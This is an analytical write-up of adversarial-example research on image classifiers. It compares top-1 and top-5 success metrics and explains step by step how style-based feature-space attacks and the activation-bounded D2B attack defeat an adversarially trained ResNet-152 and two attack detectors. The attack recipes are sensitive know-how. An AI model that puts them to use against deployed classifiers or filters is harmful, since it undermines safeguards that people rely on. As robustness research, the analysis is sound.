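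The share of errors that are harmless in this way depends on the attack. *Almost for Free* (2026) reports on an untargeted attack that passes images through a small convolutional filter. Against a ResNet, 20.1% of the successful attacks produced the label "swing" and 10.4% produced "mountain bike", compared with 0.1% per class if the labels were spread evenly. At a weaker setting, 39.1% produced "window screen". Few of the original images can have come from classes similar to that one, and the filter presumably adds a mesh-like texture that the network classifies as a window screen. The concern about easy swaps between dog breeds therefore hardly applies to an attack like this.

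Applied to a targeted attack, a top-5 rule has the opposite effect and makes success easier. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), a study of adversarial pictures made with image generators, counts a success when the target label enters the top five. The study uses this rule because some of its subjects have no exact ImageNet class. It also leaves out any picture whose top five contained the target before the attack:

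conditional success rate = #{i : clean rank of target > 5 and attacked rank ≤ 5} / #{i : clean rank of target > 5}

In one setting, 589 of 600 pictures were eligible, and the attack succeeded on 586 of them (99.49%). The 11 ineligible pictures would have counted as successes without any attack. "Top-5 success" can mean either that the true label left the top five or that a wrong label entered it, and rates under the two definitions are not comparable.

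### A worked example

Xu and colleagues (2021) scored the same model, trained with the method of Xie and colleagues, with and without the top-5 rule, so their results show how the rule changes the numbers. The two rows of accuracies below come from their paper, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Measure | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no attack | 61.25% | 78.12% |
| Accuracy under untargeted PGD | 12.50% | 27.15% |
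| Failures with no attack | 38.75% | 21.88% |
| Failures under PGD, all images | 87.50% | 72.85% |
| Failures under PGD, initially correct images | 79.6% | 65.2% |
| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | 48.75 | 50.97 |

PGD's success rate over all images is about 15 points lower under the top-5 rule than under the top-1 rule. But 21.9% of images fail the top-5 test without any attack, so even this stricter rule credits the attacker with errors it did not cause. Counting only images that were classified correctly before the attack lowers the success rates to 79.6% for top-1 and 65.2% for top-5.

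The success rates of 79.6% and 65.2% assume that the attack corrected none of the model's initial errors, but altering an image sometimes does correct an error. When Xu and colleagues merely passed images through the style attack's decoder, the model's top-5 accuracy rose from 78.12% to 82.37%. PGD is designed to raise the loss on the true label, so it should seldom correct errors. If it did correct some, fewer of the images classified correctly after the attack would be ones the model had initially classified correctly, and the true success rates would be higher.

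The table also allows a rough test of the argument about near-identical classes. If PGD mostly swapped one breed of dog for another, the true label would usually stay in the top five. Subtracting top-1 accuracy from top-5 accuracy gives the share of images on which the true label ranks second to fifth, which is 16.87% with no attack and 14.65% under PGD. The true label is therefore still in the top five for about 44% of the model's ordinary errors but only about 17% of its errors under attack, so PGD usually pushed it out of the top five.

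This result shows that, for a full-strength pixel attack on this model, the top-5 rule changes the success rate but not the conclusion. Accuracy even falls slightly more under the top-5 rule. The result doesn't show that the top-1 errors were hard to cause, because PGD keeps running after the prediction has changed, and many images may have gone through an easy label swap before reaching a worse error.

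The 2022 results are harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues do not state in the main text whether they left out images that the ResNet-152 already got wrong. If they counted every image, and about 22% failed the top-5 test without an attack, BIM's 58% success rate would correspond to only about 46% of initially correct images. A comparison with the 2021 PGD attack weakly suggests that they left out the initially misclassified images. The PGD attack changed pixels by about as much as this BIM attack, and its top-5 success rate was 72.9% over all images but 65.2% over initially correct ones. The second figure is closer to 58%, and within sampling error of it if the sample was 100 images. However, the two attacks may have been tested on different networks.

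### Attacks that aim at the wrong rank

The strongest objection to the top-5 rule is that standard attacks don't optimize for it. BIM and the activation-bounded attack both raise the cross-entropy loss on the true label, but that loss can be high while the label is still among the top five predictions.

An attacker guided by the loss can prefer an image that fails under top-5 error to one that succeeds. Suppose that for one image, a wrong label has a logit of 30, the true label 20 and every other label 5. The loss is about 10, which is very high, but the attack fails because the true label ranks second. For another image, five wrong labels have logits of 10.5, the true label has 10 and the rest are far below. The loss is only 2.2, but the attack succeeds because the true label ranks sixth.

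The mismatch arises from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The derivative with respect to a wrong label's logit is that label's probability. Once one wrong label has nearly all the probability, the attack mostly raises that label's logit and does little to raise the other four needed for a top-5 error. Top-5 errors are still common because the attack keeps lowering the true label's logit.

Another widely used objective has a similar fault. Ganeshan and colleagues describe a version from Carlini's work that maximises the gap between the highest rival logit and the logit of the network's original prediction. Only one rival enters the formula. A loss suited to the top-5 rule would use the fifth-highest rival instead:

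gₖ = z₍ₖ₎ − z_y

Here z_y is the true label's logit and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th highest logit among the wrong labels. A positive g₁ means a top-1 error, and a positive g₅ means that at least five wrong labels outrank the true one. g₅ is −15 for the first image above and 0.5 for the second, so this loss ranks them in the same order as the rule.

The bandlimiting study generated adversarial images to push the true label out of the network's top five predictions. It noted that these images are stronger than ordinary adversarial images, even though the top-5 criterion is easier on the defender. Its defence, which relies on random sampling, stopped over 97% of them for each of four attack methods. That figure doesn't show how often the network's first answer was correct, because the defence only had to bring the true label back into the top five.

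When an attack uses a top-1 loss, its top-5 success rate is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. This may affect pixel attacks more than feature-space attacks, because they can change the image only slightly and so depend more on optimizing the right goal. If so, the top-5 measure would exaggerate the advantage of feature-space attacks over BIM. Running both with g₅ as the loss would test this.

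A user may also care only about the top label. A program that sorts photographs or blocks forbidden ones usually acts on that label, so an attacker who changes it has succeeded. Top-1 error is therefore the natural measure of whether the network's answer can be trusted, while top-5 error is suited to measuring how badly an attack disrupts the network's predictions.

### Where the rule came from

In 2022, Xu and colleagues described the top-5 rule as consistent with the literature and cited the feature-denoising paper by Xie and colleagues. Xie and colleagues instead reported top-1 accuracy throughout, and their white-box attacks were targeted. Xu and colleagues cited the same paper after explaining the logit-gap score, which does not appear in it either.

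In 2021, Xu and colleagues at Purdue correctly wrote that the denoising paper evaluated only targeted attacks, and they added untargeted tests scored by both top-1 and top-5 accuracy. By 2022 they were using only the top-5 score for the robust network. They may have had in mind the custom of reporting top-5 error on ImageNet, which goes back to the dataset's annual competitions. The 2019 bandlimiting study is also a proper precedent for the rule, but they did not cite it.

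The weak citation doesn't make the top-5 rule wrong, and the rule's stricter standard makes it harder for an attack to succeed. But the 2022 success rates can't be compared directly with results in the paper that introduced the network. Xie and colleagues' 39.2% robust accuracy for the plain ResNet-152 implies a success rate of 60.8%, which is close to BIM's 58% only because several differences happen to offset one another. The 60.8% figure is a top-1 score for a targeted attack with a limit of 16 levels, while the 58% figure is a top-5 score for an untargeted attack with a limit of about 10.

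### Measuring the rank itself

A cut-off at five is arbitrary, because an attack that moves a label from first place to sixth counts as a success while one that moves it to fifth does not. Ganeshan and colleagues proposed recording the ranks instead. The old label's new rank is where the network's original top label ranks after the attack, and the new label's old rank is where the wrong label that replaced it ranked before the attack. They average both over the images that the attack caused the network to misclassify.

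The two numbers measure different weaknesses in an attack. If an attack changes the prediction from "hound" to "terrier", the new label's old rank is low, because "terrier" was already near the top. If an attack targets the label the network considers least likely, the new label's old rank is very high, but "hound" may drop only to second place, so the old label's new rank is low. Ganeshan and colleagues found that existing attacks usually did well on only one of the two numbers, and designed their own attack, which disrupts the activations at every layer, to do well on both.

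Under the top-5 rule, an attack on an image that the network first classified correctly succeeds if the original label's new rank is greater than five. The average rank contains more information but can mislead, because ranks run up to 1,000 and one very large rank can dominate the average. If five attacks leave the original label at ranks 2, 2, 2, 2 and 500, the average is 101.6, although only one attack passes the top-5 test. If all five leave it at rank 6, the average is only 6, but every attack passes. Reporting the share of images whose original label falls beyond each of several cut-offs, such as ranks 1, 5 and 20, would give more information than the top-5 test alone without letting a few very large ranks distort the result. The researcher can calculate these shares from the logits already computed.

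## How does a style attack work, and what did it do to the robust ResNet-152?

A style attack re-renders a photograph with slightly different colours, contrasts and textures, and searches for a version that the classifier gets wrong. Xu and colleagues based the attack on the hypothesis that, during training, a network learns some features that describe the object and others that describe only how the picture looks, such as vivid or pale colours and sharp or blurred outlines. If the network relies too heavily on the second kind, an attacker can change the classification without changing the object.

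The attacker first trains a decoder that turns altered activations into natural-looking pictures. For each photograph, the attacker then searches for a small change in style that makes the target network fail.

### Style as a mean and a spread

The method comes from adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN, which Huang and Belongie introduced in 2017 for style transfer. An earlier method started from random noise and slowly optimised a new image for each pair of pictures. AdaIN can apply the style of any picture with one operation on the activations of an inner layer. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel over all its locations, then gives the channels of a content picture p the means and deviations of a style picture q:

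B′ = σ_q · (B − μ_p) / σ_p + μ_q

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the content picture, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the style picture. An activation of 3 is one standard deviation above the content mean, so it becomes 5 + 2 = 7, one standard deviation above the style mean. The channel's high and low points stay at the same locations.

On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues used the first nine convolutional layers of VGG-19, an older image classifier, as a fixed encoder that turns a photograph into 512 channels of 28 by 28 values. The style of a picture is the mean and standard deviation of each channel. A style attack adjusts only these 1,024 numbers, while a pixel attack can adjust 150,528.

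The features in this "feature-space attack" therefore belong to VGG-19, not to the network under attack. The attacker gives the robust ResNet an ordinary image, as in a pixel attack, and never edits its activations directly.

### Training the decoder

The decoder roughly mirrors the encoder. According to comments in the released code, *Feature Space Attack*, it has no normalisation layers, which would reset the means and deviations that the decoder is supposed to render.

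Xu and colleagues trained it on pairs of photographs from the same class. The encoder processes both, AdaIN combines the content of the first with the style of the second, and the decoder produces an image x_r from the result B′. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

content loss = ‖enc(x_r) − B′‖₂

style loss = Σᵢ ‖μᵢ(x_q) − μᵢ(x_r)‖₂ + Σᵢ ‖σᵢ(x_q) − σᵢ(x_r)‖₂

The content loss is low if encoding the new image reproduces the activations that the decoder started from. The style loss compares the channel means and standard deviations of the new image with those of the style picture x_q at four layers of VGG-19.

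Same-class pairs are used because two photographs of llamas, for example, have roughly the same content and differ mainly in style. The llamas may still differ in pose, number and background, but this probably does little harm, because AdaIN takes only the means and deviations from the second photograph, and these carry little information about where things are.

ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, which gives more than 800 million same-class pairs. Xu and colleagues describe training on all of them, but the released code instead sorts incoming images by class, pairs up those it holds and then discards them.

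### The formal definition

Xu and colleagues define a feature-space attack using an encoder enc, a decoder dec and a set A of permitted changes to the activations. For an image x with true label y and a target network M, the attacker solves

max over a in A of L(M(dec(a(enc(x)))), y)

Here L is the loss, as before. The definition requires the encoder to keep enough information for some classifier to label images accurately from the activations alone. It also requires the decoder to be faithful, meaning that for every permitted change a, encoding the decoded image must give back nearly the same activations, on average over images.

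A pixel attack satisfies this definition. Let the encoder and decoder both return their input unchanged, and let A contain every function that adds a perturbation δ of length at most ε. Then dec(a(enc(x))) is just x + δ, and the problem becomes

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(M(x + δ), y)

*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the paper, shows line by line that this is the usual pixel attack. The two conditions also hold, because the target network is itself a classifier of the "activations", which here are the pixels, and the decoder makes no error.

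The definition is very broad, and neither condition ensures that the attacked image looks natural. Whether it does depends entirely on A, just as the visibility of a pixel attack depends on its limit. The second condition applies to activations, not pixels. Two images can differ greatly in pixels and still have similar VGG-19 activations, so a decoder can meet the condition and still visibly alter an unattacked photograph.

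### The augmentation attack

In the main version, the feature augmentation attack, the attacker rescales the mean and deviation of every channel independently:

a(B) = e^s · (B − μ) + e^m · μ, with |s| ≤ ε and |m| ≤ ε

Each channel has its own s and m. Xu and colleagues set ε to ln(1.5) for untargeted attacks, so the attack can multiply each mean and standard deviation by a factor between 2/3 and 1.5. For targeted attacks they set ε to ln(2), which allows factors between 1/2 and 2.

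In a channel with a mean of 2 and a deviation of 1, an activation of 3 becomes 1.5 × (3 − 2) + 1.5 × 2 = 4.5 if both factors rise to 1.5, and 2 if both fall to two thirds. Under the untargeted bound, this activation can therefore take any value from 2 to 4.5. But the attacker can't choose its value separately from the rest of the channel, because the same two factors apply at all 784 locations.

Some permitted style changes produce activations that no image can give. The last step of the encoder replaces negative values with zero, so its activations are never negative. But if the standard deviation in the example grows by a factor of 1.5 while the mean shrinks to two thirds, an activation of 0 becomes 1.5 × (0 − 2) + 1.33 = −1.67. The decoder can only approximate this value. Xu and colleagues therefore keep the content loss in the attack, which discourages style changes that the decoder cannot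 render.

For each ImageNet photograph, the released code works roughly as follows:

1. Encode the photograph and start from its own means and deviations.
2. Rescale the activations, decode them and run the resulting image through the target network.
3. Combine the adversarial loss, which has a weight of 128, with the content loss.
4. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to the 1,024 style values, and update them with Adam, a standard optimiser.
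5. Move any value that has strayed past its bound back to the bound.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 up to 500 times and save the best image.

Steps 4 and 5 resemble PGD, but Xu and colleagues found that PGD's sign rule worked badly here because it led to a large content loss, so they instead used the gradient itself and capped its largest entries. The attack is white-box because step 4 requires the target network's gradients.

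### The interpolation attack

In the second version, the attacker supplies several pictures as style prototypes and can only combine their styles in a weighted average, with positive weights that add up to one. If a channel's mean is 1 in one prototype and 4 in another, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give a mean of 3.25. Each prototype's weight applies to all its channels at once, so the attacker has far less freedom than with 1,024 separate factors. Xu and colleagues report that the two versions perform similarly and use the augmentation attack by default. All the results below appear to come from that attack.

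### Does the attack change only style?

Xu and colleagues tried changing one kind of statistic at a time. Changing only the means mostly altered the background and overall colour tone, while changing only the deviations tended to affect the relative colours and the shape of the object. Most people would count shape as content, so the attack does not separate style from content as cleanly as its name implies.

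An attack that uses an encoder with three convolutional layers mostly changes colour, while a nine-layer encoder also changes outlines and textures. According to the instructions released with the code, deeper decoders do more harm to the classifier but produce less natural pictures.

In 2022, Xu and colleagues wrote that this kind of attack alters "meta-features" such as colours and styles because changes to shapes and local patterns are hard to control.

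### Results on five defences

Xu and colleagues attacked networks with five published defences. The percentages below are accuracies, so a lower number means a stronger attack. "Decoded only" means that the image went through the encoder and decoder with its style unchanged.

| Network and test | No attack | PGD | Decoded only | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, feature denoising, targeted, top-1 | 61.25 | 42.60 | 64.68 | 11.41 |
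| ImageNet, feature denoising, untargeted, top-1 | 61.25 | 12.50 | 64.00 | 1.25 |
| ImageNet, feature denoising, untargeted, top-5 | 78.12 | 27.15 | 82.37 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD adversarial training | 77.84 | 41.43 | 77.35 | 7.05 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.97 | 54.02 | 84.01 | 8.64 |
| CIFAR-10, Pixel-DP | 44.3 | 30.7 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| SVHN, adversarial training with domain adaptation | 84.84 | 52.84 | 84.81 | 2.56 |

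The ImageNet model used the method of Xie and colleagues. In all three tests, the style attack did far more damage to it than PGD did.

The decoded-only column is a control for the decoder's own changes to the image. On ImageNet, decoding alone left accuracy intact or slightly higher, so nearly all the damage comes from the 1,024 style values that the attacker optimised. Xu and colleagues take the preserved accuracy as a sign that the decoder captures the content of the images. Decoding might also remove fine detail that misleads the network, much as a mild blur would.

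A second control would be to choose the style values at random within the same bounds. If the network classified those pictures well, the failures would come from the attacker's search and not from the size of the style change. The code has a function that picks such values, but the results don't include this test.

The targeted attack left the network with higher accuracy, even though the attack could use style factors up to 2 instead of 1.5. The wider range apparently did not make up for the harder goal.

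The other four rows show the same effect on other datasets and in models without denoising blocks. SVHN is a set of photographed digits. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, and Pixel-DP certifies predictions against small changes. On these datasets the encoder had only three convolutional layers and 128 channels, so the attacker could adjust only 256 numbers. Accuracy still fell below 10%, the level expected from random guessing among ten classes.

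### Detectors and other networks

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and try to flag attacked images. Xu and colleagues tested two of these on networks without adversarial training. One, called The Odds Are Odd, adds random noise to an image and checks whether the activations just before the logits shift in a way that suggests an attack. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 99.61% of PGD images but only 0.04% of style-attacked ones, a lower rate than the 0.95% for clean images. On ImageNet it flagged 25.30% of style-attacked images and 19.20% of clean ones, so it was nearly useless there.

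The other detector, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, compares an image's activations with those of training images. On a ResNet-18 it caught 5.42% of style-attacked images and 11.32% of PGD images. Since it also missed most of the pixel attacks, its failure is weak evidence of a problem specific to style attacks.

A poster by Xu and colleagues gives results for transfer attacks, in which images made to fool one network are tried on another.

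| Network receiving the images | Style attack success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|
| A second ResNet | 68% | 62% |
| VGG | 60% | 40% |
| MobileNet | 48% | 42% |
| DenseNet | 52% | 30% |

The style attack did better on all four, and Xu and colleagues recommend it for black-box attacks. The poster doesn't give the number of images or the strength of the two attacks, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The style attack's use of VGG-19 as its encoder may also have helped it on VGG.

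### Would a person notice?

The style attack's preference rate of 41.9% is an average over 11 attack strengths. Xu and colleagues recruited 110 people and used 50 pairs of pictures at each strength, with ten judgements per pair. They called the attack "largely imperceptible" based on this average.

The robust ResNet-152's accuracy declines as the attack gets stronger, which the average does not show. The table gives the results for six of the strengths, along with the accuracy of the attacked network, an ordinary ResNet-50.

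| Largest permitted factor | People chose the attacked picture | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (decoded only) | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| 1.1 | 48.6% | 51.6% |
| 1.2 | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| 1.3 | 43.2% | 9.4% |
| 1.4 | 39.2% | 6.3% |
| 1.5 | 35.8% | 4.7% |

With 500 judgements per strength, each preference rate has a standard error of at least two percentage points. Decoding alone was therefore barely noticeable, if at all. The rate was 35.8% at a strength of 1.5, which the untargeted attacks on the robust model used. If people either spotted the fake or guessed, they spotted it in about 28% of trials at that strength (1 − 2 × 0.358). The same calculation gives 16% for the average rate of 41.9%. The study did not test a strength of 2, which the targeted attacks used.

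A larger problem is that the people in this study did not see the kind of images that broke the robust model. According to the instructions for the released code, the study used the shallowest decoder, while the attacks on the robust ImageNet model used the deepest and least natural-looking one. The 41.9% and the 1.25% accuracy together therefore don't show that nearly invisible changes defeat the robust network. The closest evidence for the robust model is the direct comparison with PGD, in which people preferred the style attack's images 40% of the time.

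Compared with other attacks that make large pixel changes, the style attack did look natural. In head-to-head trials on a ResNet-50, people preferred its images to those of the following four attacks:

- The semantic attack, which changes colour and texture (67% preferred the style attack).
- The manifold attack, which alters the internal code of an image generator (73%).
- The HSV attack, which shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture (79%).
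- The art attack, which blends in the style of artworks (89%).

The style attack and the attacks it was compared with succeeded on every image in these trials, except for the HSV attack, which succeeded on 64%. For the semantic, HSV and art attacks, Xu and colleagues used the first image that fooled the network. This choice should have helped those attacks produce natural-looking images, at least where the method starts with small changes and increases them.

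### A feature distance that leaves out style

Xu and colleagues also argue that the style attack is small in feature space, even though it changes pixels a lot. They measured the average L2 distance between the VGG-19 activations of attacked and original images. For untargeted attacks on the ImageNet model, the distance was 236 for the style attack and 227 for PGD. For targeted attacks, it was 283 for the style attack and 375 for PGD.

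However, before measuring, they normalised each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its deviation, the two quantities that the attack changes. In the earlier example, the activation of 3 normalises to (3 − 2)/1 = 1. When the attack raises it to 4.5, with a new mean of 3 and a new deviation of 1.5, it still normalises to (4.5 − 3)/1.5 = 1. With a perfect decoder, the measured distance would be zero for any change of style, even an obvious one.

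The measure captures damage to the pattern within each channel, and most of that damage comes from the decoder. Images that had only been through the decoder were already at a distance of 214 in the untargeted test. The figures support the claim that the attack leaves the pattern of activations about as intact as PGD does, but they don't show that the total change in features is small. They also concern VGG-19, not the robust network.

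### How reliable are the ImageNet figures?

The ImageNet accuracies are the same in the first preprint, the conference paper and the poster, so they are unlikely to be misprints in one version. But they have several other problems.

Xu and colleagues say they attacked 1,000 randomly selected ImageNet images, but an accuracy of 1.25% would then mean an impossible 12.5 correct images. Nine of the twelve ImageNet entries in the results table likewise don't correspond to a whole number of images. A sample of 800 would fit seven of the eight untargeted entries, allowing for rounding. For example, 1.25% would be 10 images, 61.25% would be 490 and 64.00% would be 512. The exception is PGD's 27.15%. The code processes images in batches of eight, so 800 would be exactly 100 batches. The targeted results of 64.68% and 11.41% fit neither 800 nor 1,000. Averaging over repeated runs could produce such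 fractions, but Xu and colleagues don't describe any averaging.

The decoded-only results are also inconsistent. Decoding an image without attacking it involves no target label, so the targeted and untargeted tests should give the same top-1 accuracy on the same images, but they give 64.68% and 64.00%. The two tests probably used different images, although the clean accuracy is 61.25% in both. Xu and colleagues may have measured it only once.

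Xu and colleagues may have copied PGD's targeted score from Xie and colleagues, since a new test on a much smaller sample would match the earlier 42.6% only by luck. If they did, the 42.60% and 11.41% being compared come from different images and possibly different networks.

The clean accuracies give some reason to suspect that the two papers tested different networks. Xie and colleagues' denoised ResNet-152 scored 65.30% on clean images, about four points above the 61.25% in the 2021 tests. With 800 images, chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. The plain ResNet-152, at 62.32%, would match the 2021 score much better, but so might the ResNeXt-101 that the released code loads. Different cropping or resizing of the photographs could also explain the gap. Xu and colleagues never name the architecture, and the main evidence for a ResNet-152 is the 42.60% figure, which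 they may have copied.

The model's top-1 and top-5 accuracies under the style attack are also oddly identical, at 1.25%. If both describe the same attacked images, the true label never ranked second to fifth. The cause could be an attack that strongly suppresses the true label or a copying error in the table.

None of these problems could explain the main result. Even if the sample had been only 80 images, the smallest sample in which 1.25% is a whole number of images, the model's true accuracy under the untargeted style attack would very probably be below 7%. The same model classified about 64% of decoded images correctly, and this comparison doesn't depend on the PGD figures. Accuracy also fell by similar amounts for four other defences on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where Xu and colleagues used the full validation sets, although these results come from the same group.

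The exact advantage over targeted PGD is much less certain, and so is whether the network was a ResNet-152. The firmer evidence for that architecture is the style attack's 66% top-5 success rate on ResNet152-Adv in 2022.

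## How does an activation-bounded attack work, and what did it do to the robust ResNet-152?

The 66% comes from a 2022 comparison in which Xu and colleagues tested their activation-bounded attack, D2B (Deep Distribution Bounded Attack). D2B does not limit pixel changes but penalises large changes in individual neurons, where a neuron is the value of one channel at one place in the image.

The style attack rescales whole channels by the same rule at every location, and it needs a decoder to turn the result into a picture. D2B needs no decoder because the attacker follows the gradient back to the pixels, as in BIM. Every neuron has its own limit, so one patch of fur can change while another patch that activates the same channel stays as it was. Xu and colleagues call such local shapes and patterns "content features", as opposed to colours and styles.

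The attack tries to fool a target network while limiting how much the neuron activations in a reference model can change. One network can serve as both, but Xu and colleagues got their best results with a separate reference model. For all their tests of visual quality, they used VGG16, a slightly shallower version of VGG-19, as the reference model. When they ran these tests on ResNet152-Adv, the attack therefore limited VGG16's activations but did not directly limit those of the robust ResNet.

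### Why a fixed limit on activations fails

Xu and colleagues first tried to limit changes to neurons the way BIM limits changes to pixels. They recorded each neuron's lowest and highest values on the training images and let its value change by up to a fixed percentage of that range. If a neuron ranges from 0 to 1,000 and has a value of 500 on some photograph, a 10% limit lets it vary between 400 and 600.

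A change of ten brightness levels looks roughly similar anywhere in a picture, but the significance of a change of 100 in an activation depends on the neuron's usual range and its starting value. Suppose a neuron stays below 50 on 99% of photographs and reaches 1,000 on a few. Moving it from 20 to 120 would take it from an ordinary value to a very rare one. In an example from the paper, raising an activation by 0.5 makes a large difference when it starts at 1 but little difference when it starts at 4, because many photographs produce values near 1 and very few produce values near 4.

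On a sample photograph, the fixed limit produced an unnatural picture and a weaker attack on ResNet152-Adv, with a confidence score of 46.4 compared with 77.6 for D2B. In the 2020 preprint, Xu and colleagues define this score for untargeted attacks as the sum of the logit gaps between the true label and each of the five highest wrong labels. A score of 77.6 would mean that the wrong labels' logits exceeded the true label's by 15.5 on average.

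This example changed two things, because the first version also enforced its limit by clipping activations, which works badly for separate reasons. To compare the limits alone, Xu and colleagues used the same penalty with a fixed limit and with the quantile limit described below. The quantile limit always gave better SSIM scores. People preferred its images at the larger settings but slightly preferred the fixed limit's images at the smaller ones. Xu and colleagues attributed that slight preference to chance. The quantile limit therefore seems to help mainly when the attacker makes large changes.

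### The quantile limit

Instead of limiting how far a neuron's value moves, D2B limits how far it moves in rank among the training images. Let Cᵢ(y) be the share of training images on which neuron i has a value of at most y, and let Cᵢ⁻¹ convert such a share back into a value. If the neuron's value on the original photograph is yᵢ, the attacked image should keep it between

lowᵢ = Cᵢ⁻¹(max(Cᵢ(yᵢ) − ε, 0)) and highᵢ = Cᵢ⁻¹(min(Cᵢ(yᵢ) + ε, 1))

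Here ε is a share of the training images, not a number of brightness levels. If a neuron's values follow a normal distribution and ε = 0.10, a neuron at its median may move between the 40th and 60th percentiles, about 0.25 standard deviations either way. A neuron at the 97.5th percentile, 1.96 standard deviations above the mean, may fall to the 87.5th percentile, about 1.15 standard deviations above the mean. It may also rise without limit, because 0.975 + 0.10 exceeds 1, the formula caps the sum at 1, and a normal distribution has no highest value. With a finite set of training images, the neuron could rise only to the highest value seen in training.

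A strongly active neuron can therefore change much more than a typical one, which may explain where D2B puts its changes. Xu and colleagues observed that these changes follow shapes and textures already in the photograph, whereas BIM's are spread more evenly. They saw the same pattern when they compared the two attacks with tiny limits and magnified the pixel changes two million times. This evidence is visual, and they don't report a measure of how closely the changes follow the content.

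Xu and colleagues set the limits for attacks such as D2B10 and D2B40 relative to BIM4, which is BIM with a limit of 4% of the pixel range. They measured how far BIM4 moved the most affected neuron in each chosen layer, averaged over images. D2B10 allows 10% of that movement and D2B40 allows 40%. On ResNet152-Adv, BIM4 moved the most affected neuron by 0.65 to 0.89 in quantile terms, depending on the layer, so D2B10 has limits of about 0.06 to 0.09, close to the worked example.

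The stronger settings have much looser limits. At D2B50, the limit in the deepest of the three layers is about 0.44, so a neuron at its median could move to the 94th percentile, a shift of about 1.55 standard deviations. Xu and colleagues cite D2B's smaller quantile distances as evidence that it disturbs images less than BIM4 does. But they set those distances in advance as fractions of BIM4's, so the comparison mostly confirms that the limit works.

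### Where to put the limit in a ResNet block

A network computes many sets of values between its input and its output, and the attacker must choose which set to limit. Xu and colleagues call the chosen set a "throttle plane". They wanted a set whose values are roughly normally distributed and that all the information in the image must pass through.

In a residual block, the main branch computes F(x), the shortcut carries x, and the network adds the two. A ReLU then replaces negative values with zero. Xu and colleagues tried the attack at four positions in a block of an adversarially trained ResNet-152, using a photograph of a dog. They also estimated the entropy of the values at each position, which measures how much information those values carry.

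| Position of the limit | Entropy | Does all information pass through? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the ReLU | 4.0 | Yes | More visible changes |
| After the addition, before the ReLU | 5.1 | Yes | Most natural image |
| Main branch only | 5.8 | No | Unnatural image |
| Main branch and shortcut, limited separately | 4.5 | Yes | Worse than limiting their sum |

A ReLU turns every negative input into zero, so an attacker can move a neuron's input from −4 to −0.1 without changing its output. Because the attack's limit applies to activations after the ReLU, this movement doesn't count toward it, even though the pixels can change considerably.

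Limiting only the main branch still allows changes of any size through the shortcut. Limiting the two branches separately prevents this, but shifts that are each within their limits can add up to one that exceeds the limit. Suppose the branches follow independent normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and start at their medians. With ε = 0.10, each can rise by 0.25. Their sum then rises by 0.51, which is 0.36 of its standard deviation of 1.41. That is a quantile shift of about 0.14, more than the intended 0.10.

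Xu and colleagues look for normal distributions because a normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given mean and variance. But the quantile formula works for any continuous distribution. The biggest problem with the values after the ReLU is that so many are exactly zero. The main branch had the highest entropy but gave a poor result, so checking that no information bypasses the limit seems at least as important as checking for normality.

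The final attack limits the activations of three layers at once to restrain both fine textures and larger outlines. When VGG16 is the reference model, the limits apply to the outputs of its second, fourth and seventh convolutions.

### The barrier loss

An attacker who controls pixels can't set a neuron's value directly, so D2B enforces its limits with a penalty called a barrier loss. For each neuron, the penalty is 100,000 times the 200th power of the fraction of its allowance used, so it is negligible until the neuron nears its limit and then rises steeply. The penalty is 0.00007 at 90% of the allowance, 3.5 at 95%, and about 13,000 at 99%.

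Standard barrier methods use a logarithm, which becomes infinite at the limit and is undefined beyond it. That causes numerical errors here, because one pixel step can switch on inactive neurons and push others past their limits. A penalty that starts only at the limit would not restrain neurons as they approach it. Xu and colleagues also tried a linear penalty starting at 95% of the allowance, but it slowed the attack and let more images exceed the limit.

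The attack then works as follows:

1. Run the original photograph through the reference model and compute each neuron's lower and upper limits.
2. Run the current image through both networks.
3. Combine the target network's loss on the true label with the reference model's barrier penalties.
4. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction given by the sign of the gradient.
5. If the calculation fails, return to the last image within the limits and continue with a smaller step.
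6. Stop when the attack no longer improves.

For a targeted attack, step 3 uses the target label's loss instead. A binary search finds a suitable step size beforehand, because a small pixel change can greatly change some neurons' activations.

Xu and colleagues compared the barrier with two alternatives on ResNet152-Adv, using a fixed limit of 1% of each neuron's range. The barrier kept 97% of images within the limit, and the alternatives kept none. One alternative clipped the activations during the attack, but the pixels kept changing in response to other neurons, so the activations exceeded the limit in the unmodified network, which has no clipping. The other searched first for harmful activations and then for pixels that would produce them, but such pixels often don't exist.

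With VGG16 as the reference model, some attacked images showed a checkerboard pattern. Xu and colleagues greatly reduced it by adding a penalty for neurons that shift very differently from their neighbours. The penalty raised the human preference rate from 13% to 50% at D2B10, the mildest setting, but only from 14% to 20% at D2B50. The attack's low visibility at D2B10 therefore depends heavily on this penalty, which does not involve quantiles.

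### Results on ResNet152-Adv

The attacks on the robust network were untargeted and succeeded only if the true label left the top five predictions. Distances are on the scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the root-mean-square change in brightness levels out of 255, calculated from the L2 distance assuming inputs of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Attack | Top-5 success | L2 distance | Largest pixel change | Typical change, in levels |
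|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM4 | 58% | 14.49 | 0.04 | 9.5 |
| D2B10 | 61% | 6.65 | 0.11 | 4.4 |
| D2B20 | 86% | 15.43 | 0.24 | 10.1 |
| D2B30 | 86% | 16.68 | 0.19 | 11.0 |
| D2B40 | 97% | 21.84 | 0.22 | 14.4 |
| D2B50 | 98% | 27.08 | 0.26 | 17.8 |

D2B10 did about as well as BIM4 with less than half the L2 distance. D2B40 fooled the network on nearly every image, though its L2 distance was about 50% larger than BIM4's.

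The paper's text puts D2B10's success rate "close to 0.7", but the table gives 0.61. The test of the smoothing penalty gave 67%, so the text may refer to a different run. If so, the success rates and the human preference rates may also come from different sets of images.

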